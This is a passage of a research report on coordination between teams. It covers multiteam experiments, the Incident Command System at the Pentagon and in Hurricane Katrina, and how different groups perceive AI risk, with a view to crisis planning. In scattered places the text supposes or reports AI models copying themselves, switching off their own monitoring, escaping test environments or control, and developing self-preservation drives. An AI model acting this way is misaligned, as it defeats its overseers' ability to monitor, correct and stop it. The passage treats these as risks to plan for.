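The teams' common, more distant goal is the patient's survival. The theory describes three kinds of link between such teams. They share inputs such as blood and information, they have to coordinate the timing of their work, and none can reach the common goal unless the others succeed. Even if the ambulance arrived in record time and the surgeons operated flawlessly, the patient could die because nobody had told the surgeons to prepare.

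In a simulation reported in *Teamwork in Multiteam Systems*, Marks, DeChurch and colleagues found that how well teams worked with each other predicted the performance of the whole system, even after allowing for how well each team worked internally. Teamwork between teams mattered more on missions where their goals depended more heavily on one another.

Adding teams makes coordination harder. Once there are three teams, two can form an alliance, and each has to decide which of the others to contact. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 with three teams to 105 with 15.

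### Training leaders to connect two teams

In *Leadership in Multiteam Systems*, DeChurch and Marks (2006) tested whether leaders can learn to connect teams. They put 384 students into 64 systems of three two-person teams. In each system, one team flew a simulated F-22 that could destroy only air targets, and another flew one that could destroy only ground targets. The third team planned the mission and directed the other two, but could not fly. Together they had to clear four enemy bases. A base counted as cleared only if they destroyed all its targets and both aircraft survived undamaged.

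All the leaders learned to plan and monitor a mission. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to either or both of two further kinds of training:

- Strategy training taught leaders to plan how the two flight teams would work together. For example, if an enemy plane was flying near enemy tanks, the air team had to destroy the plane before the ground team approached.
- Coordination training taught leaders to watch both flight teams during the mission and tell each what it needed to know about the other.

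Observers rated coordination between the flight teams from 1 to 5. The researchers also scored how often the teams arrived and attacked in the right order, on a scale from 0 to 16.

| Leaders' further training | Average rating of coordination | Average score for correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.46 | 8.94 |
| Coordination only | 2.52 | 9.67 |
| Strategy only | 3.03 | 9.56 |
| Both | 3.75 | 11.88 |

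Strategy training explained 20 per cent of the variance in the ratings. Coordination training had a weaker effect. It explained 5 per cent of the variance in the ratings, which was not statistically significant, and 6 per cent of the variance in the scores for correct order, which was significant. Neither kind of training had a detectable effect on coordination within the flight teams, so the improvement was in coordination between teams.

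DeChurch and Marks conclude that training improves leadership, better leadership improves coordination between teams, and better coordination improves the system's performance. Expert ratings of leadership correlated at 0.29 with the number of bases cleared, but this relation disappeared once the researchers controlled for coordination. Coordination correlated with bases cleared at 0.45 when measured by observers' ratings and at 0.63 when measured by scores for correct order. The 0.63 is probably inflated, because teams earned both the score and the bases by destroying targets.

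The training did not detectably improve performance. Strategy training had a correlation of 0.03 with the number of bases cleared, and coordination training 0.22, neither of which was statistically significant. If strategy training helped only by improving the coordination that observers rated, its expected correlation with performance would be 0.43 × 0.45, or 0.19. An experiment would need about 215 systems to detect that reliably. The study is therefore good evidence that leaders can learn to improve coordination between teams, but weak evidence that teaching them to do so improves performance.

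It also did not test how the teams handled surprises. The strategy training described four situations the leaders could expect and gave the right response to each.

*Mind the gap* (Murase, Carter and colleagues, 2014) used data from the same 64 systems to examine mental models. Participants put nine team actions in the order they thought would work best, and the researchers scored their accuracy from 0 to 4. Leaders averaged 3.63. Members of the flight teams averaged 2.34 before they met their leaders and 2.83 after the leaders' final briefing, though they had also flown another practice mission by then.

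Leaders passed on their understanding through their briefings, but each step was modest. The standardised coefficients were 0.25 from the accuracy of leaders' understanding to clear briefings, 0.28 from briefings to the accuracy of the flight teams' understanding, 0.29 from that accuracy to coordination, and 0.50 from coordination to performance. Their product is only 0.01, so very little of a leader's advantage in understanding reached the system's results by this route. A crisis group should not expect its leaders' understanding to spread through a single briefing. Leaders could ask each team to explain the plan back, which would show what the briefing had failed to convey.

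### When coordination between teams does harm

A series of experiments with US Air Force officers on a leadership course suggests that having the people doing the work talk directly to their counterparts in other teams can make things worse. *Managing Coordination in Multiteam Systems* (de Vries, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2016) describes the simulation, in which 14 officers tried to earn as many points as possible by finding and attacking targets. One team controlled drones and another gathered intelligence. A leadership team contained two commanders and two members from each of the other teams, so those four officers belonged to two teams. The group made 144 decisions in each of ten rounds.

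*Coordinated Action in Multiteam Systems* (Davison, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2012) studied 233 such systems. Direct coordination between ordinary members of different teams could harm performance. Coordination by leaders and by the officers who linked the teams helped, but only when it centred on the team most critical to the task at that moment.

The hospital example suggests why. If there are too few surgeons, the surgical team is the critical one. If the ambulance crew and the emergency department work out a faster handover, patients will only join the queue for surgery sooner, and the time the two teams spend arranging it is wasted. Someone who can see all three teams is more likely to notice that the surgeons need help.

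Lanaj, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems*, examined how 210 multiteam systems performed when their component teams made more of their own plans. The teams took more initiative and aimed higher, which improved performance. But they also took excessive risks and failed to coordinate, and this harm outweighed the benefit. For example, an emergency department might accept another badly injured patient while the surgeons start a major operation, with both counting on the last bed in intensive care.

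Central control also has drawbacks. Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems* that hierarchy both helps and hinders multiteam systems, although researchers have usually assumed that these systems need it. The number of teams may also matter. Maupin (2019) concludes in *Multiteam System Interteam Communication and Task-Critical Leadership* that when few teams are involved, either communication between teams or strong leadership on the critical task can help, and attempting both is unnecessary.

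### Defining the problem in the same way

Teams can also fail to coordinate because they define a common problem differently. Firth, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Same Page, Different Books*, call these differences representational gaps. An ambulance crew may say "stable" to mean the patient will survive the journey, while a surgeon may take it to mean the operation can wait an hour. Both use the word correctly by their own team's standards, so neither has a reason to ask what the other means.

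Firth and colleagues tested frame-of-reference training, which is meant to give people a common standard for judging a situation. Across 249 systems, the training improved coordination between teams, which in turn improved the systems' performance. This supports shared understanding more directly than the F-22 experiment does, because the benefit extended to performance.

The training worked better where teams also coordinated well internally, though the pattern depended on what each team did. This may be because a team has to act on a new understanding together. If only two people in an emergency department learn what surgeons mean by "stable", the surgeons still cannot rely on the word when anyone else from the department calls.

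De Vries and colleagues studied a different way to close such gaps, in 236 systems of officers who could switch jobs between sessions. Officers who had worked in two jobs helped teams coordinate with each other when the leadership team kept in close contact with those teams. Without that contact, systems with more of these generalists attempted fewer of the difficult, specialised tasks that earned the most points. This resembles the trade-off in cross-training. The officers chose whether to switch, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

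The samples in these four Air Force studies overlap, so together they are smaller than they look. De Vries and colleagues report that between 39 and 47 per cent of their systems had appeared in the earlier studies. All four studies also used the same simulation, so a peculiarity of that task could have affected every result.

### Loyalty to one's own team

The habits that make a team strong can weaken its ties to other teams. Members who work closely together develop their own vocabulary and routines, and a sense of who belongs. These save time inside the team but make its work harder for outsiders to follow. Mathieu and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because an organiser has to build strong teams that also function as parts of a larger system.

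*Identity Asymmetries* reports an experiment in which people who identified mainly with their own team dealt with other teams for what their own team could gain. This does not always prevent cooperation. For example, an ambulance crew that wants to get back on the road may still give a good handover if the hospital won't accept the patient without one. But the crew has little reason to mention something that would help only the surgeons. This matters because the same research found that teams that shared more information performed better together.

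Good teamwork inside a team does not have to harm coordination between teams. In the F-22 experiment, flight teams that coordinated better internally also coordinated better with each other, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.37. Firth and colleagues' finding also supports this. The tension seems to come from what members care about and pay attention to, and a skilled team can direct its attention to other teams. Organisers therefore do not have to weaken teams to connect them, and could instead judge each team partly by whether it gave the others what they needed.

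Liaison staff feel this tension most, because they have to represent their own team to the leadership and explain the leadership's decisions to their team. Murase and colleagues point out that leaders who deal too often and too closely with other groups can lose credibility in their own, because colleagues start to see them as outsiders. An official who spends months inside an AI company might understand it very well, but their colleagues in government might stop trusting their judgement. Regular visits to their own department could help, as could having two people share the role.

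### Who needs the shared model?

Giving everyone in several organisations the same detailed model would be impractical, and the evidence suggests it is unnecessary. Leaders need to understand how the teams' work fits together and which team is critical at each point. Liaison staff need to know the work and limits of the teams they connect. Other members need to know where their work meets another team's, what the other team means by key terms, and whom to tell when something changes.

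Murase and colleagues suggest a two-stage approach to building this understanding, which they leave for others to test. Leaders first agree among themselves on the order and timing of each team's actions. Each leader then explains the result to their own team, because people accept a message more readily from someone in their own group. In the F-22 experiment the leaders had trained together, so they probably started with similar ideas. Leaders from separate organisations would have to develop those similar ideas themselves.

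The closest evidence on separate organisations comes from a 2009 study by Healey, Hodgkinson and Teo, which Mathieu and colleagues summarise. It followed three civil emergency exercises, each involving 11 to 19 organisations. Transactive memory (knowing who knows what), both within teams and across the whole system, was critical to performance. Three exercises are too few to establish how much it helps.

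Organisations that rely on a shared map or display need someone to keep it accurate. The Air Force officers had a digital map of known targets, which liaison officers updated. The liaison officers depended on the other teams for information and had no authority to demand it. The map showed only what teams had already found, not what they planned to do next. A crisis group using a similar display could add each organisation's next planned action, since the others have to anticipate it.

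### NASA's crews and control centres

Spaceflight provides a field case, since a crew in orbit depends on many ground teams, some of them in other countries' space agencies. Pendergraft, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From the Past to Advance the Future*, reviewed 80 sources on NASA's crewed missions, including 30 oral-history interviews. Over 60 years, these teams adapted by changing their technology, their relationships with one another and their outside partnerships. But they were sometimes slow to change, and often did so only after a failure. The interviews focus on pivotal events, so they probably overstate how often a failure prompted change.

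One of the changes was an exchange of liaison groups, with American flight controllers working in Russia's control centre during missions and Russian controllers working in NASA's. When something went wrong, each side had people in its control room who knew how the other worked. Such an exchange also lets organisations learn about each other without merging their procedures or giving up control.

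NASA expects coordination to become harder on a mission to Mars, where a message could take more than 20 minutes to arrive. Bauer, Carter and Landon interviewed 31 current and former mission control staff about this for *Leading Autonomous Component Teams in Multiteam Systems*. The interviewees recommended shorter, clearer messages, more training before launch, and more authority for the crew. They also stressed building trust beforehand, including confidence that the other side is competent. One warned that when a real spacecraft breaks, "it will look nothing like what we thought".

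These are experienced people's opinions about missions that have not yet happened, so they help identify problems but do not show which solutions work. The missions still resemble an AI crisis in an important way, because mission control would have to coordinate with a crew it could not fully direct. A government might similarly have to coordinate with AI developers before it had settled what it could order them to do. In the laboratory, by contrast, the leadership team could direct the others at any time.

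*NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (Tekip, 2026) describes experiments on delayed communication in which volunteers lived in a mock spacecraft in Houston while participants at Michigan State University acted as mission control. The delays disrupted what the researchers call collective attention, when people from different disciplines focus on the same issue at the same time, and this harmed performance. The researchers used a computer model to extend their small sample, so the results depend partly on how well the model represents real teams.

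Research on mental models can miss that two organisations may understand a problem in the same way and still fail to coordinate, because one is working on it while the other has moved on to something else. In an AI crisis, a fixed time for joint calls and a short list of the decisions due before the next one would help everyone focus on the same issue. Northwestern University's *Project SCALE* (2024) is studying the related problem of how the understanding a crew shares with mission control changes during a long mission.

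### A common goal by design

In the laboratory, the researchers gave the teams a common goal. Neither F-22 team could clear a base alone, and neither gained anything if the other failed. The Air Force teams shared a single points total, and their performance counted towards each officer's course evaluation. Success and failure were easy to recognise because the simulation kept score.

These conditions made misunderstanding and overload the main obstacles, and training can reduce both. Mathieu and colleagues list incompatible goals and outside obligations among the things that can divide a real system. A common frame of reference will not remove either. It may make a disagreement clearer, because two organisations that now mean the same thing by "stable" or "safe" can see that they want different outcomes. Knowing this before a crisis is useful, but it does not give them a reason to cooperate,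 and rival AI developers may lack one.

Researchers could test whether the findings hold under different rewards. They could pay some component teams entirely for the system's result and others mainly for their own, then give half of each group frame-of-reference training. If the training helped only the teams with a common reward, organisers of joint planning would need to settle what each organisation stands to gain or lose before trying to build a shared understanding.

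## Can the Incident Command System replace shared understanding?

The Incident Command System is a standard set of roles, terms and planning steps that lets separate agencies respond to an emergency as one temporary organisation. It replaces some shared understanding, because people who have never met can immediately know who reports to whom. But it seems to work best among agencies that have already trained together, and it doesn't diagnose the problem or give them a reason to cooperate.

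### From California's wildfires to a national rule

Over 13 days in the autumn of 1970, 17 major wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 buildings and killed 16 people. *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980) reports that the fire services were willing to cooperate but had no central source of information about the fires, so they struggled to decide where to send scarce crews. They also used different terms, procedures and radio frequencies. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System* adds that too many people reported to one supervisor, and that "probably the worst problem" was unclear or missing objectives.

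Seven federal, state and local agencies then worked with researchers on FIRESCOPE, a joint programme that produced the new system. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the agencies agreed on common terms in 1976, and by 1981 the major fire services of southern California were using the system widely, and increasingly for emergencies other than fires. But Chase reports that the partners, though they did similar work in the same region, could not agree on how to set up their communications or what standards to use for processing data.

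Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California* describes how the programme became the model for the National Incident Management System. President George W. Bush ordered the system's creation in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security published it in 2004 and required all levels of government to use the Incident Command System.

### How the system works

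The system divides the work into five functions. Command sets the objectives. Vendrell's guide for security staff describes the other four: operations carries out the plan, planning collects information and tracks resources, logistics supplies equipment and facilities, and finance records the costs. One person can perform all five at a small incident and hand them over as the incident grows.

Each supervisor directs only a few people, about five according to the Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Incident Command System*. If every supervisor directs five, the four levels below the commander contain 780 people (5 + 25 + 125 + 625), but the commander deals directly with only five. The disadvantage is that a message between two people at the bottom of different branches passes through seven others if it follows the chain of command. The system therefore lets people exchange information directly,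 while orders follow the chain.

Under the Incident Command System, everyone uses the same names for roles and places. A "staging area", for example, is where arriving crews wait for an assignment. For each operational period, often 12 hours, the commander approves a plan that sets out the objectives and who will do what. At larger incidents the plan is written, so the night shift can read what the day shift was trying to achieve.

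When several agencies have legal authority over an incident, they can form a unified command. Their commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan, but each agency keeps its authority. For example, if a fire crosses from a national forest into a town, the Forest Service and the town's fire department would write one plan together instead of two separate ones.

### The first day at the Pentagon

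On 11 September 2001 hijackers crashed an airliner into the Pentagon and killed 184 people. Three organisations had a legal claim to take charge. Arlington County's fire department was responsible for the fire, the military controlled the building, and a presidential directive gave the FBI authority over terrorist attacks. The county's after-action report, which draws on interviews with about 475 participants, describes how the response developed.

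| Time | What happened | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 09:38 | The aircraft hits the building | |
| 09:41 | A battalion chief takes command | An early-arriving officer takes charge |
| 09:48 | Assistant Fire Chief James Schwartz takes over, and FBI agent Chris Combs joins him a minute later | Transfer of command, and liaison |
| 09:50 | Schwartz creates separate branches for firefighting and medical care | Limited span of control |
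| 11:30 | Schwartz sets up an operations section near the crash site | Operations |
| 13:10 | A chief from a neighbouring county starts to lead planning | Planning |
| 13:30 | Schwartz tells an officer to organise supplies | Logistics |
| About 18:00 | Schwartz explains the system to every organisation present | Move to unified command |

The unified command included the county police, the FBI, the military and the federal disaster agency FEMA, though the fire department kept final authority. Its members met four times a day, and section heads set new goals before each 12-hour shift. The fire department remained in command for ten days while the FBI collected evidence. The FBI then took over the site, and a week later the military regained control.

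The structure helped strangers work together. Military doctors and nurses volunteered and took direction from the county's medical officers, and rescue teams came from as far as Tennessee and New Mexico. Many in the military did not know the system, but they cooperated once Schwartz explained it.

However, the key people knew one another. The FBI's Washington office had created a fire liaison post in 1998, and Combs, a former firefighter, had taught at local fire academies and worked with Schwartz. Local agencies also worked together regularly at events such as presidential inaugurations. Arlington County considers these relationships extremely valuable but warns that they are no substitute for planning.

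An agency could know the system and still not join it. The Washington area's council of governments had adopted the system six months before the crash. After the crash, Arlington's dispatch centre asked three neighbouring fire departments to send units to a staging area and hold them there. Two did so. The District of Columbia's department went straight to the Pentagon with about three times the force Arlington had requested, and kept its own command throughout. Its crews often worked well beside the others, but Schwartz could not be sure who was in the building.

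Common terms and markings also failed in small ways. Schwartz named the crash area "River Division" after a road sign, although the Pentagon's River Entrance is on the opposite side of the building. Some branch leaders wore the same blue vest as Schwartz, the incident commander, so firefighters mistook them for him.

A gap in liaison may have caused more harm. Schwartz cleared the whole site three times because of reports of approaching aircraft, and each time firefighters had to leave their hoses while the fire spread again. Combs was at the command post for the first warning and could check with the FBI and the airport's control tower, but no senior FBI representative was there for the second and third. The "unidentified" aircraft turned out to be carrying the attorney general and the head of FEMA.

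Arlington County concludes that an FBI representative at the post could have prevented the last two evacuations. That is plausible, but even the first warning was out of date. Schwartz ordered the first evacuation at 10:15, and the 9/11 Commission later established that the hijacked aircraft had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. Even a good liaison, who can get information sooner, cannot correct an error that the source has not yet noticed.

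Arlington County's favourable assessment of the response also calls for some caution, because senior members of the organisations involved reviewed the draft. Luck also helped the response, since many of the county's fire chiefs were at meetings nearby and several crews were already on the road because of an apartment fire.

### How fire crews adapt the structure

In a 2001 study of one fire department, the organisation researchers Bigley and Roberts identified three things that made its use of the Incident Command System flexible in changing emergencies, even though the system has a fixed set of roles and rules.

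The first was the ability to change the structure quickly. Officers added roles as a fire grew, moved people between them, and let lower-ranking people with more relevant expertise make decisions. If an approach failed, they could withdraw and reorganise. The department also let crews depart from routines and improvise, as long as this served the common objective and did not endanger others.

The third was attention to what people understood about the incident. Officers briefed their replacements before handing over, and people at each level kept a picture of the fire that suited their job. For example, a crew on a roof needs to know which beams are weak, while the incident commander may need to know only that the roof will hold for another ten minutes. Reports between levels keep these pictures consistent.

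Bigley and Roberts give good reason to think a formal structure can be flexible. But part of that flexibility came from shared understanding, which the structure helped people maintain. The firefighters also had the same employer and similar training, so the study cannot show whether agencies that rarely meet could adapt as easily.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005, when the Incident Command System was already national policy. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) reports that the storm devastated 90,000 square miles and killed more than 1,500 people.

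FEMA is supposed to coordinate with a state by sending a team to its emergency centre and forming a unified command there, according to a memo from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. But responders worked under four separate command structures, and poor coordination among them probably increased the deaths and damage, according to *Naturalistic observations of multiteam interaction networks* (2023). In *Additional Views*, a statement attached to the Senate report, six senators including Lieberman and Levin also criticise the failure to establish a unified command.

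The House Select Committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, *A Failure of Initiative*, describes a complete breakdown in communications that "paralyzed command and control". Some officials diverted trucks and supplies without telling others, and it was unclear who was helping hospitals evacuate. The committee was also perplexed that agencies had learned so little from Hurricane Pam, an earlier exercise that simulated a major hurricane hitting New Orleans.

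| | Pentagon, 2001 | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Part of one building | 90,000 square miles |
| Local responders | Intact, with help nearby | Badly damaged, including the New Orleans police |
| Communications | Overloaded, so messengers went on foot | Complete breakdown |
| Command | One commander, then a unified command that one fire department did not fully join | Four separate structures |
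| Preparation | Years of joint exercises and events | At least one relevant exercise, with few lessons learned |

A federal review quoted in American City & County's *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* found that the response "revealed a lack of familiarity with incident management". This fits the view that the system depends on earlier training. But scale alone could explain much of the contrast with the Pentagon response. Messengers could cross the Pentagon's grounds in minutes, whereas even well-trained agencies would have struggled to keep a common plan across a flooded region without working telephones.

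The Select Committee on Katrina concluded that a system in which state and local governments identify their needs and request help is adequate for most disasters, but not for a catastrophe. Officials who have lost their offices and communications may not know what to ask for. An AI developer might be in a similar position if an incident disabled the systems it used to investigate.

### Does the structure work without shared understanding?

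Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (2007) points out that no official review after Katrina questioned the basic wisdom of the Incident Command System, although responders had failed to use it successfully. If reviewers credit the system for every success and blame every failure on poor use of it, no disaster can count as evidence against it.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined nine disasters in which FEMA's urban search-and-rescue teams took part. The Incident Command System worked best when its users already formed a community and the tasks were routine for them, and less well when different kinds of organisations faced unclear or conflicting goals. Buck and colleagues concluded that the attempt to make it the basis of all disaster management in the United States would probably not succeed as intended.

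Their study is the most direct evidence that the structure depends on shared understanding. But it covers only nine disasters, and responders who know each other may also be better equipped or face easier tasks. The system's original designers also assumed some shared understanding. Chase writes that coordination under the system presumes that agencies use the same terms in their daily work and train people to a common minimum standard.

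Moynihan argues that a clear chain of command may not be enough, because the Incident Command System is a hierarchy placed on top of a network. It has one commander, but most of the people under that commander still work for other organisations, which can contest the commander's authority or withdraw their staff. The commander therefore has to rely on trust for some of the cooperation that orders would secure within a single organisation. Schwartz, for example, had no practical way to make the District of Columbia's fire department obey him.

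Some evidence also suggests that structure can make up for missing experience. Niler and colleagues tentatively found that team cognition matters less in teams with a clear leader. In an earlier study of a poultry disease outbreak in California in 2002 and 2003, Moynihan describes animal-health officials who learned the Incident Command System during the response, partly from Forest Service staff. They had months to learn it, which responders to a fast crisis would not have.

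Both readings are partly right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The structure can replace much of what people would otherwise need to know about one another's organisations, such as whom to call and who approves a request. It cannot replace a common understanding of what is happening, though its briefings and written plans help people build one. It also doesn't provide trust, which people mostly have to develop beforehand. A crisis group with little time to prepare would do well to agree on the structure first and use joint exercises to practise diagnosing problems.

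This judgement rests mainly on case studies. No experiment has given some agencies the system and withheld it from others in a real disaster, and reviewers usually know how the response turned out before they judge how well people coordinated.

### What the system assumes

The Incident Command System depends on somebody having the legal authority to act. At the Pentagon, three organisations had overlapping powers, but each knew roughly what its own were. A unified command would not by itself give a government the power to make an AI developer switch off a model.

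A private company can take part in a unified command. In American oil-spill responses, the company responsible for the spill usually joins federal and state officials in the command, as BP did after Deepwater Horizon in 2010. But federal law makes that company liable for the clean-up, and a federal coordinator can direct its work. A government that wanted a similar arrangement with AI developers would need to settle liability and authority before a crisis.

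People without legal authority may also need a way to be heard. *Pathways of representation in network governance* (2022) examines ten of the most jurisdictionally complex American wildfires of 2017 to identify which structures gave affected groups a voice. Its starting point is that representing many interests can conflict with acting quickly on expert advice. Safety researchers outside government and the AI companies could easily be left out of an AI crisis group for the sake of speed, even if they understood the model's behaviour best.

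The system also assumes that responders can recognise the tasks. Firefighters arriving at a burning building know that they have to find the occupants and contain the fire, even if the building is unusual. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* is a case study of how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried to fit the system to emergencies in which much of the work is finding out what the threat is. An AI crisis could also begin with developers unsure whether a model had copied itself or only tried to. The group would then need investigators as much as an operations section, and would have to revise its plan whenever the investigators learned something important.

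Finally, the system assumes that the agencies want broadly the same outcome. The fire department wanted to save lives and the FBI wanted to preserve evidence, but they could agree that rescue came first. An official who wants a dangerous model withdrawn and a developer who fears losing customers to a rival may not agree on priorities.

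## Do AI developers, safety researchers and officials understand AI risk alike?

AI developers, safety researchers and officials worry about many of the same harms, especially the deliberate misuse of AI. They seem to differ more over how a disaster would happen, what would count as a warning, and when to act. No published survey appears to cover all three groups with the same questions, so comparisons between them are indirect. Views also vary so much within each group that a planner cannot infer what people think from where they work.

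### Which harms matter most?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The best recent source on officials is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Its 111 survey respondents were all US national security practitioners, and 87 per cent worked for the government or had done so. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, mostly at universities, in the summer of 2024.

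| Survey | What respondents chose | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Their top three concerns from 24 risks | Weapons and cyberattacks (27%), centralisation of power (24%), disinformation (22%) |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The top three threats to US national security | Misuse by adversaries (72%), disinformation (51%) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | One main worry, in their own words | Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) |

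Deliberate misuse ranks first in all three surveys, and false information is among the leading answers in each. The percentages are not comparable, because respondents chose from different lists or were given no list. The Delphi experts also agreed less than a ranking suggests. If they had picked at random, each risk would have been in the top three for 12.5 per cent of them, and the most common choice was in the top three for only about twice that share.

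The form of the question also affects how alarmed a group appears. Only 3 per cent of the researchers O'Donovan surveyed named existential risk as their main worry. But Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites an earlier survey in which about 40 per cent of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. The same people could give both answers, because someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may still worry more about a harm they already see, such as fraud.

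Those two surveys are now mainly of historical interest. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

### The same probability with different causes

The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5 per cent from AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 per cent from weapons and cyberattacks. Weapons and cyberattacks require someone to use AI to do harm, while dangerous capabilities could also cause harm by accident or because an AI system pursues goals of its own.

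Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that, even within one category, experts may have pictured different routes to the same level of harm. They counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. One expert could therefore have reached 21 per cent by imagining a surge in online crime, and another by imagining an engineered pandemic.

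People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe may react differently to the same news if they expect different causes. Suppose two members of a crisis group both put the chance at 20 per cent, but one expects terrorists to misuse a model and the other expects a model to escape human control. They then learn that a model has switched off its own monitoring. The first sees no connection with terrorism and stays at 20 per cent. The second thinks this news is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, so their odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of about 56 per cent.

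Conversely, two people who start at 5 and 50 per cent but both expect a loss of control would move to 21 and 83 per cent. They would still disagree about the number, but they would look for the same evidence and could predict each other's response to it. By the definition used in research on teams, this pair has the more similar mental models.

Field's survey comes closest to comparing the groups' mental models directly, though it included no officials. In it, 111 people with training or experience in AI rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

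| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups gave similar answers on whether AI will try to preserve itself, but differed on whether people could turn it off. Field concludes that experts tend to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Those who saw it as a tool were less familiar with AI safety research.

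The sample is too small to describe whole professions. The published averages are all multiples of one-seventh for safety researchers and one-fourteenth for industry staff, so they probably come from only seven and 14 people. The gaps on the last two statements are large enough that chance alone probably does not explain them. But most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme, so they may think alike for reasons that do not apply to safety researchers elsewhere.

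There used to be even less evidence on officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) could cite only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. In October 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the national security survey, brought people from industry, government and research together to discuss its results (Verman and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*). Organisers of a meeting like this could compare the groups' mental models using Lim and Klein's method, by asking everyone to rate how closely pairs of causes, warnings and responses are related.

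### What would count as a warning?

Among the national security practitioners, 39 per cent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level abilities in every field, and 39 per cent were sceptical. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. Many agreed, however, that no institution has a procedure for acting on a warning sign.

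The institute recruited respondents through professional networks rather than at random, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so people already concerned about AI may be overrepresented. But the survey closed on 15 July 2026, before the disclosure that summer of several incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments. Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that these incidents would surely have influenced the answers.

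AI developers have put some of their warning signs in writing. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks at three companies, as they stood in July 2026:

- OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.
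- Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the result. It applies when a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".
- Anthropic's main safety policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. However, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that a separate Anthropic framework sets out tiers of cyber risk.

The same model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's. To see why, consider how Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for one kind of attack:

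expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that each succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. In an invented case, there are 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $2 million. If a publicly available model raises the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, it adds $100 million of expected harm a year. If the developer gives access only to a few vetted users, the added harm might be $5 million. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so a threshold based on ability would apply to both, while one based on harm might apply only to the public release.

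Regulators have used a third kind of trigger, the amount of computing used in training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while a US order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have exceeded the first threshold but not the second, regardless of its capabilities.

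Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for all companies, though each company could set stricter ones. They think this is feasible for cyberattacks and for AI that automates AI research, but they found too little evidence to set a minimum for biological weapons. Even before common thresholds exist, each developer in a crisis group could tell the others which events would trigger its own policy and what it would then do, so that nobody takes a company's silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

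### Terms with several meanings

Some apparent agreement comes from using one word for different things.

| Term | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field | Better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists |
| Catastrophe | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage | More than a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses |
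| Loss of control | A model leaves its test environment and its developer stops it | AI agents spread across networks and nobody can stop them |
| Incident | A model ignores a restriction it was given | A model follows badly written test instructions |

The two meanings of AGI come from Tkeshelashvili's and Field's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined, so the 51 per cent of their respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable may have meant different things by it. The first meaning of catastrophe comes from a California law on AI safety and the second from the Delphi study. A forecaster could consistently think the first kind of catastrophe almost certain and the second unlikely.

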